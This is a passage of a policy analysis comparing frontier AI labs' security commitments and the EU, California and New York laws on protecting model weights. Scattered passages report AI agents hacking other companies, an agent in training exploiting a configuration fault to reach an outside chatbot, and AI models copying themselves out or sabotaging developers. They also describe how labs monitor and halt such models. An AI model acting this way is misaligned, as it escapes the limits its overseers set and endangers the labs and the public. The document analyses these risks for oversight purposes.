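| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate research | Criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies | "Maintain or improve" current protections |
| OpenAI, April 2025, plus posts from August and November 2026 | "High" or "Critical" capabilities, and each step from research towards release | In the 2026 posts, mainly its own models | Standards "must stay ahead" of the risks, according to a post |
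| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Set capability thresholds | Those matching RAND's levels 2 to 4 | Only when a model crosses a threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | High or critical risk | No particular class | Only when a model moves up a risk level |
| xAI, August 2025 | Nothing; one standard for all models | Motivated attackers other than states | None stated |

The last three texts date from 2025, and the companies may have revised them since. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed RAND's scale most closely. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. But these recommendations were for the whole field, and Google said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

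Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta would not release a model it rated high risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical. It would protect a critical model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. "Commercially practicable" is a weak standard, because a lab acting in its own commercial interest may spend nothing on defence against the most capable states.

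xAI promised security good enough to stop a motivated attacker who isn't a state from stealing critical information about its models. This sounds static, but a lab has to keep working to meet it, because criminals who couldn't break in last year may be able to this year. The promise stays the same, however, when a new model becomes valuable enough to attract a state.

OpenAI may also "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025). It said it would not do so lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Anthropic's policy also depends partly on competitors, so at least three of the five labs have made some promises conditional on what others do.

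### Who ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record. The company put its ASL-3 standard into force in May 2025, and its report on the standard described security measures to protect model weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic's record of policy updates (2026) lists more detailed plans from October 2024, including research tools that work without direct access to the weights, blocks on devices that miss critical updates, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of offices for listening devices. Anthropic called these plans non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place.

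About a week before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic narrowed it by changing a footnote. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and every insider working for a state.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the reasoning in its changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's filters, was a more likely route than theft, and that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing a model. For automated AI research, it was worried about models sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

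The argument about jailbreaks has some force, because a jailbreak can spread online in a day. However, Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, whereas nobody can recall weights that a thief has published. The reasoning also leaves out other motives for theft. A state might want the model for cyberattacks, a competitor might want to avoid the cost of training its own, and an insider could help either.

### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

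Critics then questioned whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard. The company runs its models partly in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access to those systems. One critic argued that data-centre executives at those companies clearly fit this definition.

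If they do, ASL-3 doesn't cover them and so leaves out many more people than the few employees Anthropic had mentioned. If they don't, Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. That is demanding, because ASL-3 covers corporate spies and some of the cloud companies develop competing models.

An Anthropic employee, giving a personal impression, took the second view. They thought ASL-3 covers partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. They did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' controls. They added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an attacker whom ASL-3 excludes as a security incident.

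The critic replied that the number of people who could get at the machines mattered and authorisation didn't, since almost nobody at the partners had it and a thief wouldn't need it.

The critic had the stronger argument about the wording, but that doesn't show the weights were exposed, because encryption can stop someone who runs a machine from reading what is on it. To find out, an assessor would have to inspect the partners' machines as well as Anthropic's own systems. The dispute would have mattered less under RAND's SL3, because it covers insiders.

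### What version 3.4 promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a much firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that in practice this meant Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

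Version 3.0 replaced this with two sets of measures: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks every frontier developer should take. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps the same structure. Its main security provisions are:

| If models can ... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
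| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security research; record and analyse all critical AI development | Roughly RAND SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, but in the other two it promises less than it thinks the industry needs. This gap could matter soon, because the company considers it plausible that its models will reach the third row as early as the start of 2027.

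Even the recommendation in the third row may be too low. Anthropic says a developer should be able to argue that theft wouldn't significantly help anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, cause a catastrophe. But it suggests security roughly at SL4, and only SL5 is meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. A lab that had just automated AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

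The duty to "maintain or improve" is ongoing but limited. Anthropic may replace particular measures with others that are at least as robust. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a companion document that lists the company's current goals, says Anthropic will keep adapting its defences as attack methods evolve but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Anthropic could therefore keep its promise by keeping its defences equally rigorous, even if attackers improved and its yearly risk of theft rose from, say, 5% to 10%.

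If Anthropic falls short of its promises, it mostly has to disclose that, and a security failure doesn't automatically stop training or a release. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and describe any notable changes to its safeguards since the previous one. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board hears about those that involve a real safety risk. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

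Tighter security has also slightly reduced the number of people who can hold the company to account. Until July, Anthropic had to share the fully unredacted Risk Report with all staff who have regular clearance. Now it has to share it with at least 200 employees. The company said some details are sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation as it grows.

### Why Anthropic won't promise SL4 alone

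Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from cooperating but each party loses by acting alone. If one careful lab paused to build stronger protections while the others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The careful lab would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

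The argument is better for some kinds of theft than for others. In an invented example, four labs have equally capable models, and a state has a 20% chance of stealing each one, independently of the rest. Its chance of getting at least one is about 59%. That falls only to about 50% if one lab cuts its own risk to 2%, but to about 8% if all four do. If only one lab has such a model, however, it can cut the state's chance from 20% to 2% by itself. A lab is in that position whenever it trains a model that no rival can match, even if its lead lasts only a few months.

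Version 3.4 partly allows for this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are weaker.

A third commitment also covers less capable models. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it does not promise to delay anything to do so. This could make security at the leading labs rise together. But Anthropic needs strong evidence of what a competitor has done, and labs keep many of their defences secret to avoid helping attackers. The commitment may therefore work well only for safeguards that competitors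 publish.

### What became of Anthropic's security goals

The roadmap sets goals with dates, and Anthropic grades itself against them in public. They are "not hard commitments", according to version 3.4. The roadmap's list of updates and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive with the original wording, show what happened to each of them:

| Security goal | First deadline | Position on 19 October 2026 |
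|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April, with two projects |
| List what a research environment under extreme security would need, with likely costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that ties a model's answers to a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Met, under a new name |
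| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open; Anthropic has added two areas |

The third goal deals with sabotage. An intruder might alter a model after training or swap it for another, and customers would go on using it. Anthropic's prototype checks that answers come from the intended weights. To build it, the company began signing all the text its models produce internally, which has already revealed one harmless fault.

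The second goal shows the main strength and weakness of flexible targets. In May, Anthropic postponed the work so that the same people could speed up the long list of ordinary improvements, which it expected to do more good. That was sensible a few weeks into its company-wide security push. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It hoped that finishing the study would give it "a more confident and grounded view".

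By October, Anthropic had built trial environments, run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and examined the systems that would take longest to change. It had started to use some of the necessary controls and planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security to match, although the original goal included it. The October update doesn't report the results other labs would most want to see, which are how much productivity was lost and whether Anthropic still doubts that isolation is feasible.

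In February, Anthropic listed seven candidates for its moonshot projects, and it chose only one, the secure research environment. The other six included a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs and an attempt to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and protect them better. Anthropic may have pursued these in other ways. But the two ideas address insiders and research secrets, the areas where there is the least public evidence for its defences.

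The largest open goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to make a strong majority of the security improvements on its list. That target fits poorly with the roadmap's statement that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". If Anthropic made 18 of 20 improvements, an attacker might still exploit the weaknesses that the other two would have fixed. However, the list has become longer as the company has grown. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centres of its own.

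### Hacking ability as a trigger

Anthropic's triggers leave out offensive hacking, the ability most likely to have changed its attackers' plans. The policy covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that work against their developers, and automated research. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, hacking therefore has no chapter, rating or threshold, but it was still the biggest cause of changes in the Risk Report, including in its appendix on the security of model weights.

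Anthropic named Mythos's hacking ability as one of the reasons for its security push in 2026. To its credit, the company responded to a threat that its policy doesn't require it to address, but another management team could do less under the same policy.

The Risk Reports also give outsiders information they would otherwise lack. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was sceptical of the reports at first. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he concedes that he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it "rather alarming". His concession depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

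### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, requires safeguards at two levels of capability. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with a "High" capability before deploying it. For a "Critical" capability, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

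OpenAI has acted on these triggers. In June 2025, it added security controls as its models approached the High threshold in biology, according to its account of preparing for Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Hacking ability alone therefore leads to stronger safeguards at OpenAI.

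But a trigger helps only if the lab judges the model correctly and in time. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which reports his explanation, also says that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023.

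The clearest commitment to strengthen safeguards as the threat grows is in OpenAI's August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which says the company's standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of the risks from its models. By then, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It had also removed vulnerable shared services, cut standing privileges and arranged its networks so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

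These steps are expensive, and they are stronger evidence of commitment than the sentence they accompany, which includes no measure of "ahead" and no penalty for falling behind. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that labs should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to formalize the practice.

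OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes its safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of separation, and has its strongest models continually try to break out.

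Once OpenAI staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal chat. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and monitors all such use, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data where it shouldn't go. Hacktron got into OpenAI's code through a staff account with roughly this kind of access, so the same monitoring might catch an outsider who had taken over an employee's agent.

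One incident tested an OpenAI promise. Under the August rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and people began to check three minutes later, but they did not stop the work for two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It now also has a central control that speeds up the last step by stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people still have to decide to give the order.

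Most of these measures guard against harm caused by OpenAI's models, and only some help prevent theft of the models. An isolated network does both, since it closes routes by which stolen weights could leave. Sandboxes and tests of a model's behaviour do little against a bribed researcher or a spy among the contractors. The November post could easily give readers a better impression of OpenAI's defences against theft than it justifies.

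### Which promises last

A promise creates a standing duty if the lab can break it by doing nothing. Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports is the clearest example because it has deadlines. OpenAI has a similar duty under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations in California and the European Union. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must formally review the framework at least every 12 months. Both duties require a lab to reassess its security, but it could fulfil them without improving anything.

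xAI's pledge about attackers who aren't states and Anthropic's aim of being highly protected against most would-be thieves are both promises to stop certain attackers. Such promises become harder to keep as attackers improve, but a failure may never be detected. Google's and Meta's clauses require a fixed standard of security for each level of model capability. A lab that meets the standard has nothing more to do until it trains a more capable model, even if attackers get much better tools in the meantime.

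### Do flexible goals let standards slip?

Anthropic bases its case for flexibility on its experience with fixed requirements. Earlier versions of its policy listed required controls for each safety level, and the company found these lists "overly rigid" for capabilities that didn't exist yet. RAND's fixed lists go out of date in much the same way. A lab that has promised a particular measure may spend months on it when another would stop more attacks. Anthropic avoided this in May 2026 by postponing the study of isolated networks.

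Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic has to make only a "strong argument" and can change the policy's contents whenever it likes. He expects the company to do mostly what it believes is right, but sees little in the policy that would seriously constrain it.

The policy's history supports his worry. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and in the next version of the policy it extended the interval to six months. The company argued that the shorter deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which may well be true. In the same revision, it dropped a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation. It then dropped its promise to protect against insiders in May 2025 and its promise to pause in February 2026. Anthropic gave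 a reasonable explanation for each revision, but together they show how much a company can change a promise when it also decides what the promise means.

Anthropic's reported security work has so far increased despite the flexible wording of its promises, with a push in the spring and new goals added in October. But the company was under intense public scrutiny, and its models had just become much more attractive to thieves. It is much less certain that the effort would continue through a year with no embarrassing incidents and a competitor close behind.

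Labs benefit most from flexibility in choosing security measures, since they need to replace controls that no longer work. They have much less need to change which attackers they promise to defend against, and flexibility there does the most harm because a lab could exclude a difficult attacker shortly before a deadline. A stronger clause would commit the lab to defending against named attackers by a set date and specify what it will stop doing if it misses that date, while leaving its engineers to choose the defences. Anthropic's old commitment came close to this, but an ordinary policy revision was enough to remove it.

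## What does the law require, and does it require improvement?

European Union law requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately, which means doing more as the risk grows. California requires large labs to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, but neither state sets a minimum level of security the plan must meet. US consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading customers about security. Outside government contracts, no federal statute sets a security standard for frontier labs.

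| Law | Who is covered | Security duty | Updating | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk" on the EU market | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | Continuing; at least a yearly reassessment for labs that follow the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
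| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a plan and follow it | Yearly review, with changes "as appropriate" | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, described "in detail" | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
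| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most companies | No deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers | A claim must stay true for as long as the company makes it | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |

### "Adequate" protection in the EU

The AI Act's very short security duty, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is, roughly, large-scale risk from frontier capabilities. The Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

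The article doesn't define "adequate". Under the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, the duty continues after a model's release. *Recital 115* extends protection, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", and under *Recital 114*, providers should continuously assess and reduce systemic risks.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. An amending law passed in 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but not these dates, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

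Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant labs have signed. A lab that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other labs must show this another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers security.

A lab that signs the Code must first set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, described in the Code as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure. This description almost exactly matches RAND's OC3 category. The goal must also cover insiders, including senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies who have got a job at the lab, and AI models that try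 to copy themselves out. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, so it could hardly serve as a Security Goal without changes.

The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", given the current and expected capabilities of the lab's models. A lab whose new model would attract foreign intelligence services should therefore add them to its goal. But the lab first judges which actors to expect, and the Code doesn't specify a capability level at which labs must defend against states.

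The lab then has to put in place measures that meet the goal. The Code lists more than 20, including these:

- The lab keeps a register of every device and place that stores the weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory.
- It checks at least every six months which people and programs may reach the weights, and it limits how fast data can leave.
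- It runs background checks on staff with access, isolates its models and inspects training data for tampering.
- It carries out frequent red-team exercises, tests the integrity of its staff and has a team that responds to alerts.

A lab may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The list also contains few numbers. For example, it specifies "regular" software updates, whereas RAND's SL3 benchmark sets a limit of seven days. This wording won't go out of date as quickly as RAND's, but it makes a breach harder for an inspector to prove. A lab must get independent security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, which a confident lab may be slow to admit.

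The security commitment for a model ends when the lab publishes or securely deletes its weights. It also doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. Downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so the commitment may soon stop covering a lab's older models.

### The legal meaning of "state of the art"

The Code defines two standards that change over time. "Best practice" means what the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk "at any given point in time". "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".

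The difference between best practice and the state of the art matters if every lab has weak security, because best practice depends on what the labs accept and would then be weak too. A lab held to the state of the art couldn't defend itself just by showing that its competitors do no better, since researchers may already have developed something stronger. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is an obvious place to look for stronger measures, and the Code mentions it as guidance against which labs can compare their own.

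However, the Code applies the state-of-the-art standard to the lab's safety framework. Individual security measures only have to be "appropriate", which the Code defines to allow best practice where that is good enough. An introductory passage adds that labs will "often" need at least the state of the art. A lab could therefore argue that an ordinary measure is enough for a particular risk, but it would have to justify the choice to the AI Office.

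A lab must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It must update the framework where necessary to keep it at least state of the art, and record what it changed and why.

For each model, a lab must also send the AI Office a report explaining how its security measures meet the Security Goal. It must normally update this report every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, even if attackers have improved a great deal in that time. A more general rule partly closes this gap by requiring the lab to list the conditions under which its case for the model's safety would fail, and to update the report when one of them occurs. If a lab lists better attack tools among those conditions, it will have to update the report when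 such tools appear.

The Code's own list of measures does not update automatically. The experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

### The AI Office's first demands

The AI Office can demand documents, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

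The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how labs stop people or AI from stealing a model. She did not name the companies that received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says some developers received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

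The AI Office is separately investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The incidents involved models getting out of a test, whereas Article 55 clearly covers the theft of a model from a lab's own servers.

The AI Office's main difficulty will be judging whether a lab's security is adequate. It would have to decide, for example, whether the lab's network could withstand ten professional hackers, and few people are qualified to judge that. The Code's lead drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and to pay technical experts much more than usual.

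### California: publish a plan and follow it

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

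That wording covers sabotage as well as theft, and insiders as well as outsiders. SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", but the natural reading includes the weights of a model that customers can use over the internet, because the lab hasn't released the weights themselves. The clause doesn't mention algorithmic insights, and the EU Code's detailed measures also deal mostly with weights.

But although the lab has to describe its practices, the law sets no minimum standard for them. The lab could lawfully publish a plan that protects its weights only against amateurs, as long as it followed the plan and didn't exaggerate what the plan achieved.

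The duty to follow the plan gives a cautious lab a reason to promise little. Suppose one lab promises SL4 and reaches SL3, while another promises SL2 and reaches it. Only the first has broken the law, although the second lab's weights are easier to steal. Under a duty to reach a specified level, such as the EU's, the second lab would be in breach instead.

OpenAI has a separate framework for its Californian and European obligations, so SB 53 probably doesn't require it to keep promises that appear only in its better-known Preparedness Framework. Those promises could still break the law if they are misleading, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

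A lab can weaken its plan at any time without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may also redact details to protect its security or trade secrets, so outsiders will often be unable to tell whether it has followed its plan. SB 53 therefore relies heavily on staff to report violations. It protects employees who work on these risks if they do so, and it requires large labs to offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

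*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law "lacks updateability". A state agency must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The agency has no power to raise the security duty.

### New York's version

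New York came close to requiring more. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Americans for Responsible Innovation said that version required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections and forbade releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026.

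The changes replaced much of the text with California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the same clause on unreleased weights and the same yearly review. The bill as first introduced would also have required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

What remains is stricter than California's law mainly in how labs are supervised. Labs will pay for a new state office and file a statement with it every two years covering their owners, addresses and contacts rather than their security. The office may write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring labs to disclose more. Further disclosure could make labs' defences easier to compare, but the office probably can't set a minimum level of protection.

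### When a lab must report stolen weights

Both state laws require a lab to report unauthorised access to its weights as a critical safety incident only if the access "results in death or bodily injury". This leaves a gap, because the duty would normally not apply if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it. If somebody is hurt, the lab has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states require a report within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

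The EU Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in itself. A lab that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a theft, and must also report a theft it reasonably suspects. These reports go to the regulator, so the public might still not find out.

### False and broken security claims

No federal rule requires a lab to publish a security plan, but section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

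The agency has often applied this to security. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption while providing weaker encryption. Zoom settled without paying a fine but had to run a security programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years.

A lab's specific claims carry the most legal risk because they can be proved false. "We encrypt all customer files" can be checked, while "we take security seriously" is too vague to disprove. A promise can also be deceptive, for example if the company never intended to keep it. Anthropic openly describes its dated security goals as non-binding, which makes it harder to argue that a missed deadline misled anyone.

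Poor security can also be legally unfair, even if the company made no claims about its security. The FTC then has to show that the poor security caused, or was likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by any benefits. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could use this power against the hotel company Wyndham after hackers stole customers' payment details. In 2018, another court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order demanded reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do.

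These powers fit the theft of customer data better than the theft of model weights. A customer whose private documents leak has clearly been harmed, while much of the harm from a stolen model may fall on people who were never the lab's customers.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The documents could show whether the companies' public assurances matched what their staff knew. A subpoena is a way to gather evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law.

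### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could raise the American standard or lower it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set binding standards, including minimum safety measures, and to update them as the industry improves. The Trump administration has pushed for one national law instead of separate state laws, and the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White see the RAISE Act as in tension with that effort.

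SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode it without adding a federal security duty, labs would no longer be legally required to publish and follow a plan. This is a real possibility because Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill in Congress that would override some state laws. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic would rewrite the override provision after criticism from safety advocates, who thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. As of early December 2026, labs had no general federal security standard to meet.

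### One unchanged plan under each law

A hypothetical lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue publishes a security plan in January 2027. To stop professional criminals and insiders, the lab promises to encrypt its model weights, install critical updates within 14 days and hire an outside firm to test its defences once a year. Over the next two years it follows the plan exactly and releases two more capable models, but never changes the plan. By January 2029, criminals routinely exploit new flaws within a day. This example assumes that the laws stay the same.

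The lab may have done everything California requires. It has to review its plan each year, but it can conclude that no change is appropriate. If it skipped the reviews, the attorney general might struggle to punish it, because a missed review isn't on the law's list of punishable failures. The attorney general could argue that the lab broke its own plan, since the plan has to describe how the lab revisits it. The law requires new public reports on catastrophic risk for the two new models, but it doesn't require stronger security.

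New York would treat the plan the same way. The lab would also have to renew its statement of owners and contacts, and answer any further questions the new office's rules required.

In the EU, the lab could not defend the plan for long. If it had signed the Code, it would have had to reassess its framework at least twice and explain before each release how its measures would meet its Security Goal. Installing updates within 14 days no longer keeps out professional criminals, so the lab would have to patch faster or add another protection that works. If it kept to the plan, it would be breaking its commitments even if nobody had stolen anything, and it could be fined up to about $300 million. If it had not signed, it would still have to persuade the AI Office that its protection was adequate.

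The FTC could not object to the promise about updates, because the lab kept it. But if the lab's website also assured business customers that their files were safe from professional criminals, and its security team knew that this was no longer true, the lab would have to improve its defences or remove the assurance. Consumer protection law would usually accept either.

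## What does "best in class" mean when labs are compared with their peers?

A lab with "best in class" security protects itself at least as well as its peers do. The phrase is easy to hear as an answer to three different questions:

- Is the lab ahead of other AI labs?
- Does it match good practice at banks, cloud companies or defence firms?
- Could it stop the attackers it faces?

A lab can have better security than its rivals and still fall short of an ordinary bank. Even a lab whose security matches a good bank's can lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service. Customers and governments mostly care whether the model gets stolen, and they can't learn that by comparing labs with each other.

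### Three labs and one attacker

Suppose labs A and B are at SL2 on RAND's scale and lab C is at SL3. A state-backed group targets all three with OC4 operations, and a lab needs SL4 to withstand those. C has the best defences of the three, but the group would probably still steal its weights.

| Situation | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | C's rank | Would C probably stop an OC4 operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
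| Starting point | SL2 | SL2 | SL3 | First | No |
| A and B improve | SL4 | SL4 | SL3 | Last | No |
| All three get worse | SL1 | SL1 | SL2 | First | No |
| All three reach SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | Joint first | Yes |

Suppose lab C has the best defences of three labs. If both rivals improve enough to overtake it, C drops to last even though its own defences haven't changed. If all three labs get worse together, C stays first while becoming easier to steal from.

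Better security helps C against a thief who would settle for any of the three labs' models. Suppose, with invented figures, that one operation has a 90% chance of success at A or B and a 60% chance at C. A sensible thief starts with A or B. But C loses this advantage as soon as it has a model its rivals can't match. Two independent operations against C, each with a 60% chance, would have an 84% chance of at least one success. C's better security also does little for the public, because a thief who avoids C still ends up with a frontier model.

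Real labs may be in much the same position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that security varies across the industry and may be too weak to stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. Anthropic has said that no frontier developer can currently stop the strongest state attackers, which would mean that even the lab with the best defences cannot stop them.

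### How labs describe their own security

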